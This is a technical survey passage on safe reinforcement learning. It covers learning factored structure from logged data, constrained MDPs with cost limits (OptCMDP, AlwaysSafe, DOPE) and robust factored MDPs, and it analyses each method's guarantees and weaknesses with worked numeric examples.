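Met-Rmax uses the k-meteorologists method, which keeps a list of candidate parent sets and discards those with larger squared errors. Simão and Spaan calculate the error as $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the candidate gave to the value that occurred. For yes-or-no variables this is the usual squared error, but with more values it can favour the wrong parents. For example, a machine might have one normal state and four equally likely faults, and run normally with probability 0.96 when cool and 0.84 when hot. If it is hot half the time, a candidate that includes temperature has an average error of 0.1049. A candidate that ignores temperature and always predicts 0.90 has a slightly lower error, 0.1041, so with enough data the learner would discard the right candidate. This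 cannot happen in SysAdmin, where every variable has two values.

### Experiments on three problems

Simão and Spaan tested both structure learners on Taxi, on a two-way SysAdmin ring of nine machines, and on Stock-Trading, the simulated market with three sectors of two stocks each. The baseline chose actions at random, with better actions more likely. For each log size, they repeated the experiment 50 times, scored each new policy by its average return over 1,000 trials, and reported the mean with the 1% and 99% quantiles.

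On Stock-Trading, the learner that knew the structure found the optimal policy from about 50 trajectories. The learner that had to infer the structure with k-meteorologists needed 200, and flat SPIBB, which ignores the structure, needed 10,000. At 40 steps per trajectory, these amount to about 2,000, 8,000 and 400,000 steps. The methods' relative performance was similar on SysAdmin.

On Taxi, both structure learners were slightly more cautious than the flat method. Simão and Spaan explain that lists of parents describe this problem poorly. Its four variables are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. Whether a pick-up succeeds depends on the first three, so $d$ must be at least 3. With $d=3$, any two different candidate sets together contain all four variables, and SLF-Rmax's rule has to compare their predictions for complete states. Simão and Spaan required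 20 observations for each such comparison, while flat SPIBB needed only 10 of each state-action pair. Taxi does have some independence, since the taxi's position makes no difference to a pick-up if the passenger is already on board, but a fixed list of parents cannot express this. (A decision tree could, and they leave trees to future work.)

The k-meteorologists learner was even slower on Taxi because two candidates had to disagree 2,000 times before it discarded one. The settings for all three problems were as follows:

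| Method | Setting | Taxi | SysAdmin | Stock-Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SPIBB | observations needed | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Factored SPIBB, structure given | observations needed | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| SLF-Rmax's rule | observations needed | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| | tolerated difference | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| k-meteorologists | observations needed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| | tolerated difference | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
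| | disagreements before discarding | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |

As in their Factored SPIBB experiments, Simão and Spaan tuned these values separately for each problem, which Engelen and colleagues describe as common practice.

The methods' different settings also affect the comparison. On SysAdmin, flat SPIBB had to observe each of 5,120 state-action pairs 100 times before every pair was known, which takes at least 12,800 trajectories. With the factored methods' threshold of 10, it would have needed at least 1,280 trajectories. Stock-Trading is better evidence for structure learning, because the flat method had the lower threshold there and still needed 50 times as much data as k-meteorologists.

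A tolerance of 0.30 is large for a safety method. For a yes-or-no variable, it lets the learner overlook a parent that changes a probability by up to 15 percentage points. The 1% quantile of 50 runs is roughly the worst run, and a method that fails in 2% of runs would still have a 36% chance of showing no failures in 50.

### Skipping settings that never occur

SLF-Rmax requires $m$ observations for every comparison between candidates. In the experiments, Simão and Spaan relaxed this rule and compared only settings that had occurred at least once. Without this change, the learner could not find the structure of Taxi, where some settings never occur. But the safety theorem requires a KWIK learner, and they do not show that the learner is still KWIK under the relaxed rule.

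In the ten-variable example, suppose the logs contain action $a$ often, but never with $X_1=X_2=1$. Under the original rule, the learner must compare every other candidate with $\{X_1,X_2\}$ in that setting, and it returns ⊥ because it has no data for the comparison. If it skips the comparison, even an irrelevant set such as $\{X_3,X_4\}$ can pass, because $a$ has done no harm in any logged setting. The learner then predicts that $a$ is harmless at $X_1=X_2=1$, and the new policy may take it. The k-meteorologists learner avoids this mistake. It keeps $\{X_1,X_2\}$ as a candidate because nothing in the logs contradicts it, and returns ⊥ because that candidate has no data for this setting.

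The change also explains why, on SysAdmin and Stock-Trading, the number of true parents missing from the sets chosen by SLF-Rmax's rule did not fall steadily as the logs grew. With few logs, the learner ignored many settings and could choose a structure. As more settings appeared, each with only a few observations, it went back to returning ⊥ until it had enough data on all of them. The learner can therefore be more likely to predict when it has less data. With k-meteorologists, the number of missing parents dropped suddenly once the logs were large enough for all the learners to reach the required number of disagreements.

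### What a careful baseline leaves out of the logs

Both structure learners depend on what the baseline happened to do. Suppose each machine in the nine-machine ring is down 5% of the time, independently of the others. Three particular machines are then all down in one step out of 8,000, so ten observations of that setting take about 80,000 log entries for each action. The k-meteorologists learner needs such settings to fill in its tables. SLF-Rmax's rule with $d=3$ also compares settings of six machines. Six particular machines are all down in one step out of 64 million, so ten observations would take 640 million entries. These combinations would be more common in the real ring, where failures spread between neighbours. The better the baseline is at preventing failures, the longer the new policy has to copy it in states where several machines are down.

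The structure can also be impossible to identify from the baseline's logs, even in states the baseline visits often. If the baseline takes $a$ only when $X_1=X_3$, we cannot tell from the logs for $a$ which of the two variables matters, as in the earlier example of the warning light. With k-meteorologists, the new policy would then never take $a$ in states where $X_1\neq X_3$ and the remaining candidates disagree.

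Copying the baseline works only in states where the baseline specifies an action. Simão describes a case study by Kosiorek (2020) in a simulated steel plant, where a hand-written rule decided when to launch each ladle of molten metal. SPIBB and Factored SPIBB steadily improved on the rule, with higher output and less idle time. But the rule covered only the states the plant reached by following it, so a small departure could lead to a state with no specified action.

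Simão advises collecting logs with a policy that produces more varied data. This helps the learner, but where the missing data concern dangerous states, collecting them requires some of the unsafe trials that learning from logs was supposed to avoid. The baseline policies in the three experiments chose actions partly at random, so their logs were more varied than a cautious operator's would be.

The designer can instead supply some of the missing information, as with the shield of Galesloot and colleagues. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded learners with little logged data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

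Other methods learn about danger from past violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) presents FOCAL, which uses logs that include violations to learn whether it can satisfy a safety constraint. To test it with few violations, the experimenters kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on every task tested, but its return was generally lower. They could not test it without any violations, because fewer than 3% of the trajectories had zero cost.

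### Estimating a new policy's return from old logs

Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues had learned structure from logs before Simão and Spaan, in *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics* (2015), but their aim was to estimate how well a given new policy would do without running it. In their example, a company chooses which advertisements to show, and its managers will not test a new policy without strong evidence that it is no worse than the old one.

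Their algorithm, G-SCOPE, avoids comparing all sets of parents. For each variable it starts with no parents and repeats two steps:

1. For every other candidate variable, measure how much adding it would change the predicted distribution in any setting with more than $N$ observations.
2. Add the variable with the largest effect, or stop if that effect is below a threshold or no setting has enough data.

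G-SCOPE then simulates the new policy in the resulting model. Its running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but it can miss parents that matter only in combination, as in exclusive-or. The theory assumes that such cases do not occur, that the strongest parents have more influence than any non-parent, and that non-parents have little influence once the learner has found the strong parents.

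With horizon $T$, $n$ variables and at most $d$ parents each, the error in the estimated return is, with high probability, at most

$$T^2(\delta^*+n\varepsilon^*),\qquad \varepsilon^*=(4d+1)\varepsilon+dC_2+d^2C_3,$$

where $C_2$ and $C_3$ allow for influences the greedy search may miss. The term $\delta^*$ depends on how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the baseline's. For each variable $i$, Hallak and colleagues measure this by

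$$\psi_i=\max_{v,a}\frac{\sum_t \Pr(\text{parents}=v,\ \text{action}=a\mid\text{new policy})}{\sum_t \Pr(\text{parents}=v,\ \text{action}=a\mid\text{baseline})}.$$

If the new policy uses a setting that the baseline never produced, $\psi_i$ is infinite and the bound is useless. But $\psi_i$ depends only on the parents' values, so it can be small even if the two policies visit different states. In the SysAdmin example, the baseline never rebooted machine 5 while machine 3 was down, so that state-action pair is missing from the logs, but each of its components occurs elsewhere in them.

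When G-SCOPE leaves out one of a component's parents, its estimate for that component is an average over the situations the baseline produced. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.05 when its neighbour works and 0.5 when the neighbour is down, and the baseline keeps the neighbour working 98% of the time. If G-SCOPE has too few cases with the neighbour down, it leaves the neighbour out and predicts a failure rate of 0.059. Under a new policy that lets the neighbour stay down half the time, the true rate would be 0.275. G-SCOPE never outputs ⊥, so it doesn't warn that its prediction may be unreliable.

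In the experiments, G-SCOPE did about as well on Taxi as a learner given the true structure, and better when there were extremely few trajectories, because it used a simpler model. On random problems with 20 yes-or-no variables, it was slightly worse than the learner given the true structure but much more accurate than two methods that did not build a model. It also beat those two methods on the video game Space Invaders, where the variables were the 1,024 bits of the console's memory and nobody knew whether the factored assumptions held.

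These tests also had good coverage, since the baseline chose actions uniformly at random. They used far too little data for the theorem's bound to be useful. For the 20-variable problems, with up to four parents and 200 steps, keeping the bound below a tenth of the highest possible return would require more than three trillion observations per setting, even with $C_2=C_3=\delta^*=0$. The experiments on these problems used at most 200 trajectories.

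Simão suggests using such a method as a final check. The operator would split the logs in two, compute a policy from one part, estimate its return from the other, and keep the baseline if the policy fails the check. The estimate needs separate data because a learner that picks the best-looking of many policies tends to pick one whose return it has overestimated. But both parts come from the baseline, so the second is likely to have the same gaps as the first.

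### Structure learning from logs since 2022

Later work uses tools from causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data. FOCUS, the method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (2022), uses statistical tests of conditional independence to find which variables influence which. It significantly outperformed the methods it was compared with on standard benchmarks. However, its error bounds assume that the true structure is given. The paper leaves a bound for learned structure to future work because the uncertainty in such a structure is hard to quantify.

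*CausalGDP* (2026) uses logs to estimate a graph linking states, actions and rewards. The graph guides a policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. Because the method estimates only one graph, it cannot fall back to the baseline when plausible graphs disagree. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) still assumes that the structure is known. It also assumes independent samples, but consecutive entries in a policy's logs are generally dependent.

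*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives guarantees for a related problem, in which only a few of many features affect rewards and transitions and the learner does not know which. The guarantees can hold with fewer samples than features, and they require the logs to cover only one good policy, such as the optimal one. Adding sparsity to a standard method that estimates values by least squares can fail in this setting, but actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, still give useful guarantees. However, logs from a baseline that needs improving may not cover any good policy, since a better policy may depend on actions the baseline never takes.

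## Keeping within a cost limit while learning online (2020–2026)

Logs from a careful baseline contain little data about the situations it avoided. An agent can fill these gaps by learning online, which means acting in the environment as it learns, but then every policy it tries has to be safe, not just the last one. Most theory on this problem uses constrained MDPs, which have a separate cost signal and a limit on its expected sum.

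### Constrained MDPs

Write $C(s,a)$ for the cost function, with values from 0 to 1. In episodes of $H$ steps, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^\pi\le c_{\max},$$

where $V_R^\pi$ and $V_C^\pi$ are the expected sums of reward and cost over an episode and $c_{\max}$ is the cost limit.

The best policy may have to choose actions at random. If a high-reward action has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the agent earns the most reward within the limit by taking that action one time in ten. How much cost the agent can incur in one state also depends on what it does in all the others, so planners can't use the usual method of working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state. They instead use the same kind of linear program as Zhang and colleagues, with the cost limit as one more constraint.

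Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, measure a learner by two kinds of regret. One is the reward it loses compared with the best safe policy. The other is the constraint-violation regret over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_C^{\pi_k}-c_{\max}\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Without the brackets, an agent that alternated between policies with expected costs of 0.2 and 0 would have no regret under a limit of 0.1. With the brackets, it adds 0.1 every other episode. A violation regret of zero means that every policy the agent ever ran was within the limit.

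### Why OptCMDP breaks the limit

Efroni and colleagues' main algorithm, OptCMDP, repeats three steps in every episode:

1. Compute a confidence interval for every transition probability, reward and cost.
2. Among all the constrained MDPs that fit these intervals, and all policies, find the combination with the highest return that respects the cost limit.
3. Run that policy for one episode and update the counts.

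In step 2 the agent can assume the lowest cost in each interval, since this leaves it the most freedom. It therefore assumes that an action it has never tried in a given state has zero cost. In the eight-machine ring, that applies to all 2,304 state-action pairs at the start. OptCMDP keeps separate counts for each step of the episode, so with 40 steps it would have 92,160 costs to learn.

Efroni and colleagues use optimistic cost estimates to keep the best safe policy among the permitted ones in every episode. If the agent assumed the highest plausible costs instead, it might at first find no permitted policy. But the policy an optimistic agent chooses is only sure to respect the limit in the most favourable model, and the real environment is usually less favourable.

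Both kinds of regret grow at most with $\sqrt K$, so the average violation per episode goes to zero, although the total may keep growing. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives both bounds as order $S\sqrt{AH^4K}$, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on total violation is below the worst conceivable total, $H$ in every episode, only once $K$ exceeds $S^2AH^2$, which is about 940 million episodes for the ring with 40-step episodes.

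Efroni and colleagues also analyse two algorithms that need less computation. These penalise cost and increase the penalty whenever the estimated cost is too high, as many practical methods do. For these algorithms, they could bound only the sum of the differences between each episode's cost and the limit, in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones.

### Budgets as extra variables

Unlike OptCMDP, the method that Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) present in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* uses variable structure to learn faster, though it works with a different kind of limit.

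Their algorithm, FMDP-BF, is an optimistic learner that is given the structure. Suppose there are $n$ variables and none has more than $J$ settings of its parents and the action. The leading term of its regret over $T$ steps is then of order

$$\sqrt{nHJT},$$

apart from logarithms and the cost of learning the rewards. This is better by a factor of $\sqrt n$ than the bound of Tian and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time. The improvement comes from the way Chen and colleagues split the randomness of the return among the variables. They reveal the next values one at a time and measure how much each changes the return the agent can expect. Over an episode, these contributions to the variance add up to at most $H^2$, however many variables there are. If one variable contributes a lot, the others must contribute less, so the analysis need not assume the worst for all of them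 at once. Their lower bound still leaves a gap of about $\sqrt n$.

They then apply FMDP-BF to an agent with budgets. Each action uses up some of $d$ resources, such as energy, and the episode ends as soon as the agent exceeds its budget for any of them. The best action depends on how much is left, so the state must include the remaining budgets. With two resources and 100 possible levels each, this multiplies the number of states by 10,000 and a flat learner's regret bound by 100.

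The budgets have a simple structure, however. The transitions between the original states don't depend on them, and treating each budget as a separate variable reduces the factor of 100 to about 14. An action's cost doesn't depend on the remaining budget either, and the new budget is the old one minus that cost, a rule known in advance. The agent can therefore learn each action's cost distribution once instead of relearning it at every budget level. This reduces the factor to about 1.4, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{dHSAT}$, again up to logarithms. Planning time still grows exponentially with the number of resources.

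A budget applies to every episode, which makes it stricter than a limit on expected cost, but the environment enforces it by ending the episode. FMDP-BF explores optimistically and may use up its budget repeatedly while it learns. That is fine in a game that restarts with full health. For a real robot, it is safe only if stopping is harmless wherever the robot is and the cost of the last action is tolerable.

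### A small model of the danger

Simão and colleagues wanted a learner with no violation regret at all. Their algorithm, AlwaysSafe, relies on the fact that much of a state description often matters only for the reward. If a robot arm can overheat, its recent movements matter for safety, but the location of its target does not. The relevant variables can be found from the structure in three steps:

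1. List the variables that the cost function depends on.
2. Add the parents of every variable on the list, under any action.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The list now contains all the ancestors of the cost, meaning every variable that could influence it over any number of steps. If two states have the same values for these variables, each action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each next setting of the listed variables. So the listed variables form a small constrained MDP of their own, which Simão and colleagues call the abstract model.

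The size of the abstract model depends on the structure. In the eight-machine ring, a cost for the failure of a single machine has all eight machines as ancestors, because failures can spread all the way around, so the abstract model has 256 states, as many as the original. In a one-way chain where each machine depends on itself and the one before, a cost for the failure of machine 3 has three ancestors, and the abstract model has eight states. A cost for rebooting that is the same in every state has no ancestors, so one abstract state is enough. The construction is easy to carry out but doesn't always give the smallest possible model.

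AlwaysSafe assumes that the designer knows the abstract model completely, including its transition probabilities and costs as well as which variables affect which. The agent learns everything else as a flat learner would, with a confidence interval for every transition between full states, so factoring doesn't reduce the number of trials. It helps by identifying what the agent would otherwise have to learn through unsafe trials, so that the designer can supply it in advance.

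### From the abstract policy to the ground policy

In each episode, AlwaysSafe solves a linear program similar to OptCMDP's, except that it calculates the cost with the abstract model. The solution yields two policies. The *abstract policy* depends only on the safety variables. Its expected cost follows from the abstract model alone, so it is certain to stay within the limit, whatever the agent has yet to learn. The *ground policy* depends on all the variables and can collect more reward, but it may be unsafe.

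In Simão and colleagues' example, an episode has two steps. After the first, a variable $y$ is 0 with probability $p=0.9$ and 1 otherwise, whatever the agent does. The agent has to learn $p$. In the second step, action $a$ costs 1 and action $b$ is free. If $y=0$, only $a$ earns a reward of 1, and if $y=1$, only $b$ does. The cost limit is 0.1. The cost doesn't depend on $y$, so the abstract model leaves $y$ out.

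The best safe policy always takes $b$ when $y=1$. When $y=0$ it takes $a$ with some probability $q$, for an expected cost of $0.9q$, so $q$ can be at most $0.1/0.9=0.111$. The return is $0.9\times0.111+0.1=0.20$. The abstract policy doesn't depend on $y$, so it has to take $a$ with probability 0.1 in both cases, for a return of $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$.

Now suppose the data only show that $p$ is between 0.8 and 1. An optimistic agent assumes $p=0.8$, because this makes $y=1$, the case with the free reward, as likely as the data allow. It then calculates that $q=0.1/0.8=0.125$ meets the cost limit of 0.1, but its true expected cost is $0.9\times0.125=0.1125$.

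| Policy | Chance of $a$ if $y=0$ | Chance of $a$ if $y=1$ | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | 0.111 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Abstract policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Ground policy, assuming $p=0.8$ | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
| Ground policy after tightening | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The ground policy breaks the limit even though the abstract model is exactly right. It takes the costly action only when $y=0$, so its cost depends on how often $y=0$, which the abstract model doesn't track. A variable that is irrelevant to the danger can become relevant once the policy depends on it.

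AlwaysSafe therefore tests the ground policy before running it. A second linear program computes the highest expected cost the policy could have under any transition model in the uncertainty set. Here the highest expected cost is 0.125, at $p=1$, so the policy fails the test and the agent runs the abstract policy instead.

More data would never change this result. The ground policy uses up the whole limit under the most favourable value of $p$, so it exceeds the limit under the least favourable one, however close together the two are. The agent would be stuck with the abstract policy for good. For this reason Simão and colleagues added a search that tightens the limit:

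1. Compute the ground policy for the current limit, starting with the true one.
2. Find its worst-case cost.
3. If that is within the true limit, run the policy. Otherwise lower the limit used in step 1, by more if the excess was larger, and try again.
4. If the lowered limit becomes impossible to meet, run the abstract policy.

With the settings of their experiments, the search in this example lowers the limit from 0.1 to 0.0875, then to about 0.083, and on towards 0.08. It never reaches 0.08 exactly, so a program needs a small tolerance to stop. At a limit of 0.08, the agent takes $a$ with probability $0.08/0.8=0.1$ when $y=0$, which is safe even if $p=1$. Its return is already 0.19, higher than the abstract policy's, even with very little information about $p$. As the interval narrows, its return approaches 0.20.

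Simão and colleagues prove that, if the abstract model is right, AlwaysSafe has no violation regret with probability at least $1-\delta$. They don't prove a bound on how quickly it learns to earn a high return.

### Three experiments and an independent test

Each of the three experiments consisted of 100 runs. The first has three states. Staying put has no cost and no reward, while moving on has a cost of 1 and a reward equal to the number of the current state. The agent has six steps and a cost limit of 3. Since the cost depends only on the action, the abstract model has a single state. OptCMDP earned a higher return than the best safe policy by exceeding the cost limit. All versions of AlwaysSafe stayed within the limit, but only the one with the tightening search reached the best safe return.

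The second experiment used the example with $p=0.9$. The ground policy without a test broke the limit, and the version with a test but no tightening ran the abstract policy throughout, as calculated above. Another version, which aimed for 90% of the limit from the start, switched to the ground policy after about 500 episodes, but its allowance of 0.09 capped its return at 0.19. The tightening search again reached the best return safely.

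In the third problem, the agent crosses a 4 by 6 grid beside a cliff, and walking near the edge has a cost. OptCMDP broke the limit for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe never broke it, and lost less reward while learning, because the squares it avoided to limit cost were also bad for the return. But the cost depends on both coordinates, so the abstract model keeps every variable. AlwaysSafe was therefore given the complete dynamics, which OptCMDP had to learn. The result shows that prior knowledge helps but provides no evidence about factoring, so the experimental evidence for the ancestor construction comes only from two very small problems, one with three states and one with six.

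Bura and colleagues independently tested AlwaysSafe over 20 runs of a variant of the three-state problem. (They describe the state number as a cost to minimise, but presumably they used it as a reward, because otherwise the agent could avoid all costs by always taking the free action.) AlwaysSafe again had no violations, but its performance regret grew linearly throughout the runs. The growth was slower with the tightening search than without it.

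The two sets of results may be consistent. Simão and colleagues plotted the return of each episode, where a shortfall of 0.01 is hard to see. Over 5,000 episodes, that shortfall adds up to a regret of 50. Wide confidence intervals also make the tightened policy more cautious. Simão and colleagues narrowed theirs, whereas Bura and colleagues followed the original formulas. In the example with $y$, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the interval for $p$, so the straight line would eventually bend.

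### If the abstract model is wrong

Simão and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect a model of the dangers, because nobody should deploy reinforcement learning without understanding them thoroughly. This is plausible for a map of the stairs in a building, but less so for exact probabilities. If the designer believes that a manoeuvre fails 1% of the time and the true figure is 2%, a policy that uses its whole allowance on this manoeuvre will have twice the permitted cost. The algorithm never revises the abstract model, so the agent could keep exceeding the limit indefinitely.

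Leaving out an ancestor can be worse. Suppose a movement damages the arm's motor 20% of the time in a hot room and never in a cool one, and the room is hot 10% of the time. A designer who overlooks the room's temperature would put the risk at 2%. That is the abstract policy's average risk, because it doesn't observe the temperature either. But the ground policy does, so if the movement earns the most reward in a hot room, the agent will learn to make it there, where the risk is ten times the model's estimate. The worst-case test won't detect this, because it uses the same model to calculate costs.

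The paper leaves open how AlwaysSafe handles an approximate abstract model. One possibility is to give the safety variables an uncertainty set as well and test policies against it.

### What a limit on expected cost permits

Even with a perfect model, single episodes can exceed the limit. In the example with $y$, the best safe policy has about 500 costly episodes in 5,000. An optimistic agent that never corrected its mistake about $p$ would have about 560. If the cost stands for an injury, the "safe" learner causes almost as many injuries as the "unsafe" one. A designer can lower the limit, but a limit of zero would forbid every action with any chance of causing harm.

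*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explains why learners can achieve zero violations under such a limit. They generally rely on two assumptions: that no single step can do unlimited damage, and that the agent has a baseline policy whose cost is below the limit by a known margin. The agent can then use this margin to explore. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 0.04, the limit is 0.1, and the worst possible cost of an episode is 1. The agent could explore without restriction in one episode in 16, chosen at random. The expected cost would be at most $\frac{1}{16}\times1+\frac{15}{16}\times0.04=0.1$, which counts as safe.

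*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the cost limit at every step, which is stricter because a low cost at one step cannot make up for a high one at another. But it allows violations during exploration and bounds only their total.

### A safe policy instead of a safety model

Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE, keeps every policy it runs within the cost limit with high probability, without using variable structure. It requires a strictly safe baseline policy whose expected cost is known, and it runs that policy for the first $K_0$ episodes. It then plans optimistically about rewards and transitions, but adds a margin to each action's estimated cost, with a larger margin for actions it has rarely tried. Its performance regret grows only with $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of episodes.

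This requires less prior knowledge than AlwaysSafe does. A designer who has the abstract model can use it to compute a safe policy and its cost, whereas a safe policy alone doesn't reveal the abstract model. The price is the waiting time, which is of order

$$K_0\approx\frac{S^2AH^4}{(c_{\max}-c_b)^2},$$

where $c_b$ is the baseline's expected cost. For the three-state problem, with a baseline that uses a fifth of the limit, this comes to about 4,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. For the eight-machine ring, with 40 steps and a margin of 4, it is about 94 billion. AlwaysSafe can begin to explore at once.

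On the three-state problem, DOPE had lower regret than AlwaysSafe and no violations. In a second test, a base station streams video to a device and may use its fast service in at most five of the ten steps on average. Bura and colleagues left AlwaysSafe out of this test because they thought it unsuitable, but the cost there depends only on the action, so AlwaysSafe could have used an abstract model with a single state.

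*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to agents with several conflicting goals. If the agent starts with a strictly safe policy but doesn't know its cost, it can still avoid all violations by estimating that cost cautiously. If it starts without such a policy, it must find one by trial, and its total violation is at most a constant, however long it learns.

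### How many episodes a flat learner needs

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes a flat learner needs before it can return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, the answer is of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is as low as the best possible figure for an ordinary MDP, so the limit costs the learner almost nothing. If the returned policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to

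$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. For the ring with $H=40$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=4$, the two formulas give about 9 million and 920 million episodes, again without constants and logarithms. The second figure is also close to the best possible.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm penalizes cost with an adjustable weight. In each episode it alternates many times between finding the best policy for the current weight and adjusting the weight, then runs a random mixture of the policies it found. It updates its transition estimates only when the count for some state-action pair has doubled. To satisfy the cost limit strictly, it aims slightly below it, by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, so the designer has to know $\zeta$. Liu and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the rewards and costs and has to learn only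 the transitions.

"Zero violation" here describes the policy the algorithm returns, and the training episodes may break the limit. The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies used in training, from which the agent picks one at random. Some of these may be unsafe, as long as the mixture's average cost is below the limit. An operator who deploys the mixture may therefore sometimes run an unsafe policy from early in training. AlwaysSafe and DOPE prevent this by checking each policy separately.

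No flat learner can do much better than Liu and colleagues' bounds, but a learner that is given the structure might. With 20 machines, their first formula gives about 88 billion episodes. The leading term of Chen and colleagues' regret bound would suggest about 32,000 episodes if there were no cost limit and each machine's next state depended only on its own state, the states of its two neighbours and whether the agent reboots it. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Simão and colleagues prove a comparable result for a limit on expected cost. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, FMDP-BF, handles budgets that end the episode, while Simão and colleagues' AlwaysSafe still learns its transitions one state-action pair at a time.

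## Worst-case guarantees from variable-by-variable uncertainty (2025–2026)

AlwaysSafe chooses a policy optimistically and then calculates its worst-case cost. A planner can instead choose the policy with the best worst-case value across the models it considers. That value is a guaranteed minimum for the real environment, provided the real environment is one of those models. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) calculate such minimums using a separate uncertainty set for each component, and their method needs far less data than a flat learner.

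### Planning for the worst model

In a robust MDP, each state-action pair has a set of possible transition distributions instead of a single one. It works like a game. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary adversary then picks whichever distribution in the set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ is worst for the agent. The best value the agent can guarantee satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

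The planner starts with a guess for $V$ and recalculates the right-hand side until the values stop changing. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers this extension of dynamic programming and its uses in AI and formal verification.

Suppose action A always earns 1, while B earns 2 if it works and loses 3 if it fails. Based on the data, B's chance of failure is between 0.05 and 0.3. An optimistic agent assumes 0.05, values B at 1.75 and tries it, while a robust planner assumes 0.3, values B at 0.5 and picks A. If more data narrow the range to between 0.05 and 0.15, B is worth at least 1.25 and the robust planner switches to it.

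The formula allows the adversary to choose separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. This makes planning manageable but more cautious than necessary. For example, even if a machine has one fixed failure rate, the adversary can use the highest plausible rate in one state and the lowest in another.

### One uncertainty set per component

Schnitzer and colleagues' learner is given the structure, and it counts outcomes for each component as factored Rmax does. It then proceeds as follows.

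1. For every possible outcome of every component, compute a confidence interval for its probability. The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution.
2. If a component has no observations, allow every distribution.
3. For each state-action pair, let the adversary choose one distribution for each variable from that variable's set, and multiply them.
4. Find the best policy against this adversary, and report its worst-case value.

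All the intervals have to be right at once, so the learner divides the permitted chance of error, $\beta$, among them. If there are $U$ unknown probabilities, each interval is allowed a $\beta/U$ chance of being wrong. A flat learner divides the same $\beta$ among the transitions between complete states.

The eight-machine ring with shared components has 136 component outcomes. If a machine left alone can always end up either working or failed, the ring has 327,680 transitions between complete states. With $\beta=0.0001$, an outcome that has not occurred in 100 observations may still have a probability of up to 13.8% for the factored learner and 20.2% for the flat one. The flat learner needs roughly one and a half times as many observations to get intervals of the same width. Dividing the error among fewer quantities therefore helps only moderately, and most of the saving comes from pooling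 observations across states.

If $\hat V$ is the worst-case value the planner reports for its policy $\pi$, then

$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}\ge \hat V\big)\ge 1-\beta .$$

This guarantee holds for any amount of data, without a count threshold to choose. SPIBB's theorem, by contrast, guarantees nothing useful until the counts reach an impractically high threshold. With little data, the intervals are wide and the guarantee is weak, but it improves as they narrow.

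The formula applies to a single calculation. If an operator recalculates the guarantee after every batch of data and stops at the first satisfactory figure, each calculation adds to the risk of a false guarantee. With $\beta=0.0001$ and 1,000 calculations, the chance that at least one guarantee is false could be as high as 10%.

### Why multiplying intervals is too pessimistic

Step 3 is difficult because standard methods for finding the worst case rely on the uncertainty set being convex, meaning that any average of two permitted distributions is also permitted. The set for a single variable is convex, but products of such sets need not be.

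Schnitzer and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no variables, where $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. For illustration, suppose $p$ is the chance that a delivery is large and $q$ is the chance that the van breaks down. Two of the permitted models are $p=0.2,\,q=0.1$ and $p=0.6,\,q=0.3$. In the average of their joint distributions, a delivery is large with probability 0.4, the van breaks down with probability 0.2, and both happen with probability 0.10. If the two events were independent, both would happen with probability 0.08, so the average is not a product distribution and the factored model does not permit it.

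The simplest way round this is to multiply the ends of the intervals and treat the results as separate limits.

| Outcome | Range from multiplying intervals | A distribution these ranges permit |
|---|---|---|
| large, breakdown | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.18 |
| large, no breakdown | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.14 |
| small, breakdown | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.24 |
| small, no breakdown | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.44 |

The distribution in the last column adds up to 1 and respects all four ranges, but it is impossible because the van breaks down with probability $0.18+0.24=0.42$, and $q$ is at most 0.3. The ranges limit each outcome separately, so they no longer enforce the limit on $q$.

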